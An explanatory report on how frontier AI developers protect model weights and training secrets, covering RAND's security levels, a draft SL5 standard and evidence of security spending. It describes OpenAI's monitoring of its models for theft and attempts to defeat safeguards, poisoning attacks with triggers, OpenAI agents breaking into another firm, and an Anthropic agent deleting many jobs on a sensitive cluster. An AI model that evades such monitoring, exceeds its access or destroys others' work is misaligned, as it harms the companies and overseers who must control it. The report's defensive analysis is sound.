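# Security spending at frontier AI developers and the gap between recommended and implemented protections

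## What do frontier AI developers have to protect, and from whom?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models that are among the most capable. They hold finished models and research secrets that criminals, rival firms and foreign governments would want, and their defences would probably not keep out a capable state. Anthropic conceded this in a risk report of August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is, the company aims its protections at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It leaves the best state hackers and sophisticated insiders (people with authorised access) out of scope, and it believes that no other frontier developer can stop them either.

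### Model weights

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers called the model weights. They determine how the model turns a question into an answer, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that gave the field most of its terms, treats the weights as the combined product of expensive computing power, training data and years of research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

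Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of developing it. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but may be able to work that out from the weights themselves. The owner cannot get a leaked model back. By 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked, and it cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

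Frontier models take up terabytes, which makes them harder to steal. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, because they can send requests to a server. A company can therefore keep the weights on a few guarded machines and watch for large transfers. It can also limit how much data leaves its network, a measure known as egress control. With a hypothetical limit of one gigabyte an hour, copying a one-terabyte file out would take about six weeks. However, customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the company cannot keep its only copy on machines with no outside connection.

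### Algorithmic insights

Some of the most valuable things a developer knows would fit in about three lines of pseudocode, and the same cap would not delay their transfer by even a second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include new network designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks that make the finished model cheaper to run. They range in length from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code.

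An important secret can be small. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is a compact idea, and experts at RAND's workshop thought such an insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An insight also tends to exist in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in a code repository, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so a thief can copy the code, take the document or get one of those people to talk. Many colleagues need the recipe to do their jobs, which creates more places it can leak from.

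RAND's 2024 list contained 38 ways of attacking weights. The list for insights has 44, six of them new, including reading over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and hiring or talking to former employees. The twenty experts RAND consulted ranked attacks that work through people as the most serious. This ranking is a small group's judgement, not a count of incidents, but it makes sense for insights, which people can reveal in conversation.

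The two kinds of asset also overlap, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to develop the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat protecting the weights as the foundation for protecting insights. A company might still reasonably defend the two to different standards if it thinks spies want one more than the other.

### What theft and sabotage would do

Someone who steals a model's weights can immediately run the model, adapt it and sell access to it without doing any research. The developer loses all the control it has over an ordinary customer, including the ability to revoke access. An incident from April 2026 shows why that control matters. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several of its models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within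 90 minutes of learning of it, by rud.is's account, and the contractors never accessed the weights.

Stealing a model's weights also strips away its safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations because the model is skilled at hacking. It sells a public version, Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader filters that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 with no filters at all.

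Stolen insights take longer to become useful, but they stay useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards, provided they had the necessary computers, data and engineers. A criminal gang without those resources could do little with a training method except sell it to someone better equipped.

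A rival company or state that has the equipment could gain a lot by stealing a developer's insights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival that stole a year's worth of insights could match the victim's results with roughly a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. This matters to governments because insights can make up for a shortage of chips. RAND points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models came close to leading American ones on several tests while reportedly using a tenth of the computing power. The example supports that claim about chips, though it is not a case of theft, and analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

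RAND leaves open whether the spread of an insight harms anyone besides its owner. The spread of a technique that improves medical reasoning has different consequences from the spread of one that makes it easier to build a weapon.

Some secrets fall outside both categories, such as a discovery that a model helped to produce and that a thief could carry out in a notebook. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that could break widely used encryption. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reported that the agency thinks an adversary who stole those findings, or reached them independently, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. American officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed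 hackers*.

Unlike a thief, a saboteur changes the model or its training, and may take nothing. He might corrupt a training run, or poison the training data so that the finished model reveals secrets in response to a certain trigger. The developer may then be selling a model it should no longer trust, whereas theft leaves the developer's model working as before. Honest mistakes can look much like sabotage from outside. rud.is describes an AI agent at Anthropic that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a highly sensitive cluster. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

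### Five classes of attacker

Stopping a foreign intelligence service requires very different defences from stopping an amateur. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. The table gives RAND's definitions, which the 2026 follow-up reproduces unchanged.

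| Attacker class | People and time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely thwart most of these efforts |
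| OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have less money and skill but significant access | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | SL4 can likely thwart most of these operations |
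| OC5: the few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of these operations |

The steps between levels are uneven. From OC4 to OC5, the budget grows a hundredfold and the staff grows from the size of a small firm's to that of a large one's. RAND put resentful researchers and ransomware gangs together in OC3, though they have little in common, because a company has to invest about as much to stop one as the other, even if it would buy partly different protections. OC4 operations are routine for the top states, and RAND estimates that each can carry out more than 100 of them a year.

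These figures date from 2024, and AI has probably made them too optimistic. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's original study, expects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will empower attackers with few resources. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals using its Claude models in hacking operations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarizes the report as concluding that state hackers have lost their skill advantage over lone criminals. Cases caught by one company can't prove so broad a claim, and those hackers were using Anthropic's models rather than trying to steal them. Still, $10,000 very likely buys a better attack now than it did when RAND drew up the scale.

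Rival AI companies fit the classes less neatly, because they may not need to break in. In distillation, a developer puts thousands of questions to a competitor's model through ordinary accounts and trains its own model on the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Anthropic is trying to prevent distillation, but it expects that stealing the weights will become more attractive as distillation becomes harder.

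### What a security level means

A security level describes probable protection, since "can likely thwart" leaves room for failure. For SL5, the top level, RAND says only that it "could plausibly be claimed". In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a standard still being written for that level, keeps the word "plausibly".

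Repeated attempts make a successful theft more likely. If a defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping any one operation, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A company can therefore meet a security level and still have its weights stolen. The estimate in newspaper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 measures how well the companies could resist theft, and does not show whether a theft has taken place.

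The upper levels also rest on widely differing opinions. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Above those levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Little public evidence exists to settle the disagreement, because the most capable attackers are the least likely to be caught.

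RAND's scale applies only to models that a developer keeps closed, because guarding weights that anyone can download achieves nothing. Published models can still affect how much a closed one is worth stealing. According to rud.is, GLM 5.3, which anyone can obtain, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that were true, a thief would gain little by taking Mythos 5. The further closed models are ahead of published ones, the more a thief gains. RAND's scale also measures only protection against theft, so a high rating does not guarantee protection against sabotage.

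Despite these limits, developers have adopted the idea of matching defences to attackers. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the developers' published safety policies and found that each commits its company to protecting more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves.

### Some basic terms

Security staff use "insider threat" for harm done by anyone with authorised access, including spies and angry or careless engineers. The term now also covers AI agents, since developers let them write code and run jobs on internal systems. Measures against insiders also help against an outsider who takes over an employee's laptop, because the intruder's activity appears to come from the employee.

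The damage an insider can do depends on their privileged access, meaning permission to read, copy or change the most sensitive systems and data. If this permission is always on, it is called standing access, and a stolen password works at any time. Just-in-time access is instead granted for one task and then withdrawn. Two-party authorisation requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, so that one corrupt or deceived employee cannot act alone. Anthropic lists this rule for access to its model weights, alongside limits on outgoing data. Network isolation goes further than such limits by cutting a system off from outside networks entirely or almost entirely. Its strict form is called an air gap.

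The most feared tool for getting past these defences is the zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. To find weaknesses before an attacker does, companies hire a red team to attack their own systems. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws.

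## What have security researchers recommended?

In May 2024, RAND published a benchmark for each of its five security levels, listing the minimum measures a company would probably need to stop the matching class of attacker. Most later advice on protecting frontier models builds on these benchmarks. For example, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites the five levels and recommends general security frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a baseline. RAND intended the benchmarks to help security teams judge how much protection a set of measures is likely to provide, not to serve as a formal standard for compliance.

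### How RAND drew up its benchmarks

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in security. The rest were government security specialists, security experts from industry, independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The companies receiving the advice therefore contributed heavily to it. That probably kept the measures practical, but people who would have to work under a measure may also be quicker to call it excessive.

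RAND used the interviews and published reports to compile a list of 38 ways to steal model weights. It kept an attack on the list if it found evidence that someone had carried it out against a real system, if several experts confirmed that such attacks had happened in secret, or if most of the experts who commented considered the attack new but likely.

Fifteen of the 38 attacks are ordinary hacking: running malicious code, stealing passwords, and breaking or bypassing access controls. Five are specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes the model's servers run code. Three use less obvious routes, such as reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions. Seven are physical, ranging from a USB stick left in a car park to a military takeover. Three go through suppliers, and five go through people, for example by bribery, extortion or getting a trained agent hired. Some of these attacks are cheap.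 RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND used these scores to help assign defences to security levels. A defence against a particular attack belongs in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight attacks scored 1 for every class up to organised criminals and insiders but higher for states, so a company needs the defences against them only at SL4 or SL5. The scores are rough because most experts commented on a minority of the attacks, and RAND combined their views by judgement rather than by averaging them.

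RAND concluded from the list that spending more on one kind of defence cannot make up for neglecting another. For example, excellent software security does not stop a bribed engineer.

### What RAND put first

RAND recommends starting with the basics. Companies should get email security, passwords and multifactor authentication right everywhere, because one gap is enough to let an attacker in. They should also move every copy of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems. RAND treats this as a precondition for many other measures, since a company cannot protect copies it has lost track of.

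RAND's recommendations against insiders and organised criminals emphasise giving fewer people access to the weights, hardening the software used to access them, and building independent layers of defence. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

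Better software could ease that dispute by letting researchers work with a model without copying the file. RAND suggests several ways to do this. Researchers might use only functions that the security team has approved, run any code they like on a guarded machine that tightly limits outgoing data, or work freely in a room with no network connection where nobody can carry storage devices in or out. Approving functions is difficult because even one that returns a single weight could let a thief copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

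The amount of data allowed out has to be very small. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts in total. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. However, a thief could store each weight less precisely, or take only part of the model, and still have something useful. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the model is at least ten times smaller than it is. On that assumption, an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could finish in two months. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

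Researchers agreed far more about confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a sealed area that runs approved code. RAND called it the strategic next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production use on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against physical tampering with the chip.

### The measures at each level

The table compares RAND's benchmarks from SL2 upwards. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it, so the cells show only some of the main additions.

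| Family | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Servers only, never laptops; 256-bit encryption | A few centrally managed locations on dedicated machines | Physically separate setup; hardware limit on outgoing data, such as 5% of the weights' size a year | Completely isolated network, or sealed devices built for AI models |
| Access | Relevant staff only, with hardware security keys and full logging | No standing access; at most 100 people with output-limited access, 50 on an isolated network and 20 able to make copies | Simple, specialised hardware at every external connection; a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access | Nobody works alone; no way to recover a lost key |
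| Insiders | Regular training and phishing drills; insiders are outside the threat model | Background checks for all staff; screening every six months for those with sensitive access | Programmes modelled on US government rules for classified data; occasional integrity tests | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and staff with sensitive access |
| Software supply chain | Security review of every new supplier | Inventory of all software; suppliers with possible access must be as secure as the company | Only approved programs may run; proof of how each program was built | Software from in-house teams or extremely reliable sources only |
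| Hardware | A record of every device on the network | Devices from reputable makers with no history of espionage allegations | Audits of the code inside devices; confidential computing when available | Mathematical proof that key components work correctly |
| Physical sites | Guarded data centres; logged visitors | Two locked or staffed checkpoints on every route; frequent sweeps for intruders and devices | Guards and digital systems on every route; no phones or laptops near the weights | Several armed guards at all times; frequent inspection of equipment |
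| Testing | Outside review and penetration test; bug bounty | Elite outside red team with source code and employee credentials | Red team experienced with foreign intelligence services; attempts to smuggle weights out | Dedicated team searching for zero-days |

Some requirements apply across these families. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it would hold after all the others had failed, because a state may have several zero-days ready to use. RAND also recommends larger security teams, with at least two dozen staff or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger, at SL3 and about 100 people at SL4. The SL4 team should be able to veto product decisions that weaken security.

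Some of the recommended limits are inconsistent. SL4's example limit of 5 per cent a year would allow 50 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model to leave over network connections. SL5's rules for an isolated network allow up to 50 gigabytes to leave every month, or 600 gigabytes a year, although several people must approve each transfer. RAND says the SL4 threshold needs more research, and the SL5 figure probably does too.

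### How the demands on software suppliers grow

The software supply chain shows how much the levels differ in practice. A free software package that a developer adds to the system running its models might contain an accidental flaw or a deliberate backdoor. RAND describes a 2018 case in which malicious code that stole bitcoin and wallet keys got into a widely used package. The code went undiscovered for nearly two months, and by then users had downloaded the package eight million times.

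At SL2, the security team reviews each new supplier against the company's own security requirements. A free software package may have no supplier to question, so the review might add little to the SL1 requirement to check whether trusted organisations use the software. The company must also install security updates within seven days on personal devices and 21 days on production systems.

SL3 cuts those deadlines to two days and seven days for critical updates. It also requires the company to keep an inventory of all its software and block anything known to be problematic. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the company. Code that interacts with the weights may include only the minimum of outside code, and that code must be well established. The package might therefore be acceptable on an office laptop but not on the servers that hold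 the model.

At SL4, the company allows only software that has passed a thorough review, rather than just blocking software it distrusts. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. The developer would then have to either put great effort into securing them or build its own. All software must also reach level 3 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for establishing where a program came from. SLSA helps confirm how a package was built, but does not show whether the original code was malicious. It also does not cover the package's dependencies, which the company has to check separately.

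At SL5, the developer must write the software itself or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. This would rule out most free packages, even popular ones. The developer must also make its own hardware or buy it from suppliers that equally reliable sources have vetted and recommended.

RAND recommended developing a new kind of hardware security module, a sealed device that normally uses a secret key without ever releasing it. The new version would hold a model's weights and could run or fine-tune the model on request, but would have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no existing example, but expected all models in production at SL5 to run on such devices. It thought they would require development more than new science, though it left several hard questions open, including whether and how the design should let chips synchronise weights during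 training, and how to prevent a thief from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers.

Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, was still describing what hardware-enforced protection for weights could do if someone built it.

### What changes when the secret is an idea

A sealed device can't protect a training method that a whole research team needs to know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore added five insight security levels, aimed at the same five classes of attacker. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, staff and systems so that fewer people know the whole method and fewer machines hold it. The divisions become stricter from level 2 to level 5.

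Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that levels 1 and 2 match security fundamentals and good industry practice and add little burden to daily work. They think most frontier developers might already be taking these measures. Even if they are, the measures may not be enough, because they are meant to stop only amateurs and opportunistic hackers. The experts the researchers consulted rated attacks through people as highly feasible even for those attackers.

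Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying information, an insider-threat programme, divisions within the network and checks on suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think an ordinary company could probably manage this. Levels 4 and 5 would change employees' working conditions through shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Such rules are likely to hurt productivity more than the equivalent rules for model weights, because they affect conversations and documents throughout the company.

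The framework sets out what protecting a given idea from a given attacker would probably require, but leaves developers to decide which ideas are worth the cost.

### A standard for the highest level

The SL5 Standard for AI Security, by Thiergart and colleagues, begins to turn the SL5 benchmark into detailed specifications. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The task force's technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, but it is not asking them to operate at that level today.

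The draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues updated in June 2026, contains 43 controls (individual security requirements) in 10 families. Nearly all of the underlying text comes from NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue that high-security organisations commonly use. The standard is an overlay, which keeps the catalogue's wording and adds what SL5 requires, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to change. NIST is working on its own overlays for AI systems, recently renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

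The SL5 draft starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take the longest to prepare. Chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design. Builders should install shielding against electromagnetic leaks while a facility is under construction. A company also needs time to set up a vetting programme and vet its staff. If a company doesn't start until an SL5 attack seems likely, it will have to wait years for the defences.

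Thiergart and colleagues propose putting all SL5 work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, separate "weight enclaves" hold the models and run only code that the company has tested and digitally signed. Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing data, intended to prevent theft of the weights even if the monitoring fails. Enclaves at different sites cannot connect directly, so large transfers between them require someone to carry encrypted storage devices. This could make training one model across several sites infeasible, a problem the draft lists among its open questions.

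Thiergart and colleagues also take a different approach to hardware from RAND's. They want AI chips to protect the weights by decrypting data internally and blocking the host computer from accessing it. Existing chips do not meet this standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to help isolate their memory, and chip makers do not claim that their chips protect against physical attacks.

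The draft adds less about other suppliers. Fourteen of the 43 controls cover purchasing and supply chains, but ten of those mainly refer companies to existing NIST guidance, and the other four deal mostly with AI chips. RAND's benchmarks offer developers more new advice on software packages.

### Protecting models before release

A company may have good reason to protect a model it never intends to sell. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a developer approaching fully automated AI research. They argue that a model's economic value then comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company, and less from serving customers. A rival state would have strong reasons to steal such a model, or to sabotage it to keep its owner from pulling ahead. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

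The standard therefore bases protection on capability. A developer sets capability thresholds, and any model that passes one needs SL5 protection, whether or not the public can use it. A thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist, so a developer that tightens security only at launch leaves the model exposed in the months before, when it may be most valuable to a rival.

Letting developers set the thresholds is a weakness, because a company that finds SL5 inconvenient can avoid it by setting them high. Another problem is that developers usually measure a model's capabilities after at least some training, when there are already weights to steal. RAND suggested in 2024 that companies could address this by protecting potentially risky models by default until they had assessed them.

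### Where to start, and how strong the evidence is

The sources differ on what a developer should do first. RAND generally recommends getting one level working well before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply. Thiergart and colleagues want work on SL5 buildings and chips to begin now. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would protect weights first and then add measures to protect insights, but they too advise planning early for anything that takes years.

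Most of this disagreement is about timing. A company that expects to face the most capable states by 2029 cannot finish every SL3 measure before it talks to a chip maker. RAND accepts this and says a company in a hurry should start the slow items in parallel. The choice is harder for a small security team, because a shielded building due in 2029 does not protect against phishing emails this year. For such a team, RAND's order seems better unless the team can hire more people.

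Expert opinion is of limited help in choosing between individual measures. RAND's interviewees agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which ones provided most of the protection. They disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce productivity the most, and those are the measures a company would most want evidence for.

The evidence that the attacks are real is much stronger than the evidence that the defences work. RAND backed most of its 38 attacks with documented cases, and it probably missed others that nobody has detected. But it assigned defences to security levels largely on expert judgement, and its requirement for two, four and then eight independent layers looks like a rule of thumb.

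A few measures have some direct support. RAND reports that some forms of integrity testing have deterred employee misconduct, although it is unclear how well they predict who will steal. It also cites a US Defense Department report in which almost 40 per cent of cases of employees convicted of taking data involved worrying behaviour that other people had noticed before the arrest. That supports training staff to report concerns, though it does not show how many thefts such training would prevent. The evidence for honeypots, which are decoy files or systems that raise an alarm when opened, is more doubtful. RAND includes them at SL3 but notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

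Thiergart and colleagues describe the NIST catalogue as battle-tested, but the requirements they have added for SL5 have no such track record. Their draft requires companies to screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt a model, though they acknowledge that the best available tools cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

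Limits on outgoing data are easier to test. At SL4, RAND recommends that a team start inside the protected system and look for ways to get information out, while a program repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact the internet. These tests can reveal a leak before a thief finds it. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure for how much data a company can safely let out.

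## How much do the developers spend on security?

No frontier developer appears to have published a security budget. The most likely place for one is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a registration statement filed with US regulators on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, and an operating loss of $693 million. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, nearly a third of the 335-page filing covers risks, including the theft of company secrets by state hackers and insiders. Neither article mentions a security budget, but the filing could contain one that they didn't report.

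Even detailed accounts may not show a figure for security spending. A security engineer's salary is a personnel cost, and the computers used to detect intruders are a computing cost, so a company can spend heavily on security without reporting it separately.

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public and discloses less. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company "invests heavily" in security, but the report in The Indian Express gives no amount. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI belong to larger companies, so even a published figure for a parent company's security spending would not show how much it spent on protecting AI models.

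Estimates of developers' "safety spending" also circulate, often without a source, but they don't measure security spending. Safety work includes alignment research, which is research on making models behave as people intend. A company could double its spending on that research without making its model weights any harder to steal.

The available evidence covers only parts of the developers' security budgets. It consists of engineers moved from other work, computing power used for monitoring, job advertisements and delays to new models.

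### Engineers moved to security

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also switched from training models to helping with safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

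Anthropic did this because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using many more autonomous AI agents than its existing controls could handle.

The figure of 150 engineers covers three kinds of work, and Anthropic has not said how many worked only on security. Reliability work keeps a service running but may do little to prevent theft. The figure also excludes the permanent security team and the researchers who helped, so it could overstate or understate the security effort.

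OpenAI made a similar move in August. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one anonymous source who spoke to Reuters. This is thin evidence, and the fraction is hard to interpret without knowing how many production engineers OpenAI has.

As a rough comparison, RAND suggests a 100-person security team for SL4, its second-highest security level. Anthropic's 150 engineers exceed that number, but they were product engineers on loan for a few months. They could rewrite a software service to check who is contacting it, or retire an old one. Finding a foreign intelligence agency that is already inside the network takes different skills, and the search has to continue after the engineers return to their products.

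For SL3, RAND recommends that security staff make up at least 5 per cent of the workforce at companies with more than 480 employees. Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If Anthropic already had more than 480 employees at the end of 2024, its security team would have had to grow just as fast to keep up with RAND's advice.

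### OpenAI's Defense Factory

In 2026, OpenAI ran an emergency security sprint with more than 250 people from across the company, covering more than 100 service areas. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, the work took priority over everything except critical business operations. The group may include some of the production engineers reassigned in August, so adding the two groups could count some people twice.

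The sprint grew into what OpenAI calls its Defense Factory, in which AI agents continually look for security flaws and help repair them. The agents first list the company's systems and work out which team owns each one. They then scan code for possible flaws and try to reproduce them in an isolated copy of the system, which OpenAI discards after the test. Confirmed flaws go to the team responsible. Agents write and test a patch, and people review any consequential change. The repaired system is then checked to see whether it is still vulnerable.

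OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. It probably already knew about at least some of them, because it had not finished listing its systems but was already gathering earlier findings into a shared backlog. Fixing them quickly was still useful, but it is better evidence of what staff could do once managers made security a priority than of what the agents could discover.

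The later results are more informative about the agents. The agents identified 37 per cent of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5 per cent on a running system. After this testing, OpenAI put the false-positive rate at 0.81 per cent. It later had to undo only 0.53 per cent of its fixes. These low rates are good for the engineers who receive the reports, because they see few false alarms or repairs that break something else.

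OpenAI's percentages do not show how much safer the company became, because it gave no totals. If both percentages refer to the same set, 1,000 findings from the agents would include 370 duplicates and 195 reproducible flaws, while 10,000 findings would include 1,950 reproducible flaws. OpenAI has not said how many flaws remained open at the end of the sprint or how long it lasted.

A finding that the agents could not reproduce may also have been real, because early in the project OpenAI struggled to distinguish flaws that did not exist from tests that had failed to run properly. OpenAI also found that some approved patches had not yet reached all its machines, so counting approved patches would have overstated its progress.

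All these results come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in them. It presents the Defense Factory as a model for other companies and invites them to use its security tools. The Defense Factory may well be a good model, but an outside audit with full totals would be stronger evidence.

On 2 November, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint. Researchers from the security firm Cathedral Systems will work alongside OpenAI staff, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses.

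### Computing power and lost time

OpenAI also uses computing power to monitor its own models for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. In August it estimated that this monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model and produce output, including during some kinds of training.

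The monitoring works in stages to avoid running an expensive check on everything. A detector inspects the model's internal activity each time the model produces a token, a small piece of text. If the detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

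The 20 per cent overhead applies to the computing that OpenAI monitors, not to its total computing. Monitoring a tenth of the company's computing would add 2 per cent to the total, and monitoring half would add 10 per cent. OpenAI did not disclose how much it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers.

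OpenAI has probably increased the share since then. In August it required monitoring mainly for training and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools, and for all tool use by its Astra model. By 18 November it was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The total cost has therefore probably risen, but the original percentage may not apply to the newly monitored work. OpenAI said in August that the cost varied substantially between workloads, and checking a customer's routine request may take less effort than checking a hacking experiment.

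Only part of this spending counts as protection against theft. Gold reports in *OpenAI is hardening AI testing and training in light of hacking incidents* that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said the new safeguards were meant to prevent a repeat of an incident in which the company's agents broke into another firm. The same monitoring could also catch an agent copying secrets on a spy's instructions. Anthropic has expanded its monitoring too, but did not say in its August account how much computing power this takes.

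Security work can also delay new models. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a dollar figure. The Indian Express, citing the prospectus, reported that Anthropic postponed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft.

Such delays could cost more than the security work. Anthropic's run rate, its current revenue scaled up to a full year, rose by $10 billion in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A month's delay would not necessarily cost $10 billion, because the company can keep selling its existing models and use the idle computers for something else. But if a better model is released a month late, some customers may go to a competitor, and those lost sales would not appear in any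 security budget.

### What job advertisements reveal

Job advertisements give another partial view of where developers plan to spend money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions* describes a study that treats each of about 1,080 open positions as a budget decision. OpenAI had roughly 670 of these positions and Anthropic a little over 400. OpenAI's recruitment concentrated on computing capacity, government and defence partnerships, software tools, and trust and safety. Anthropic's covered AI research, applied research and security.

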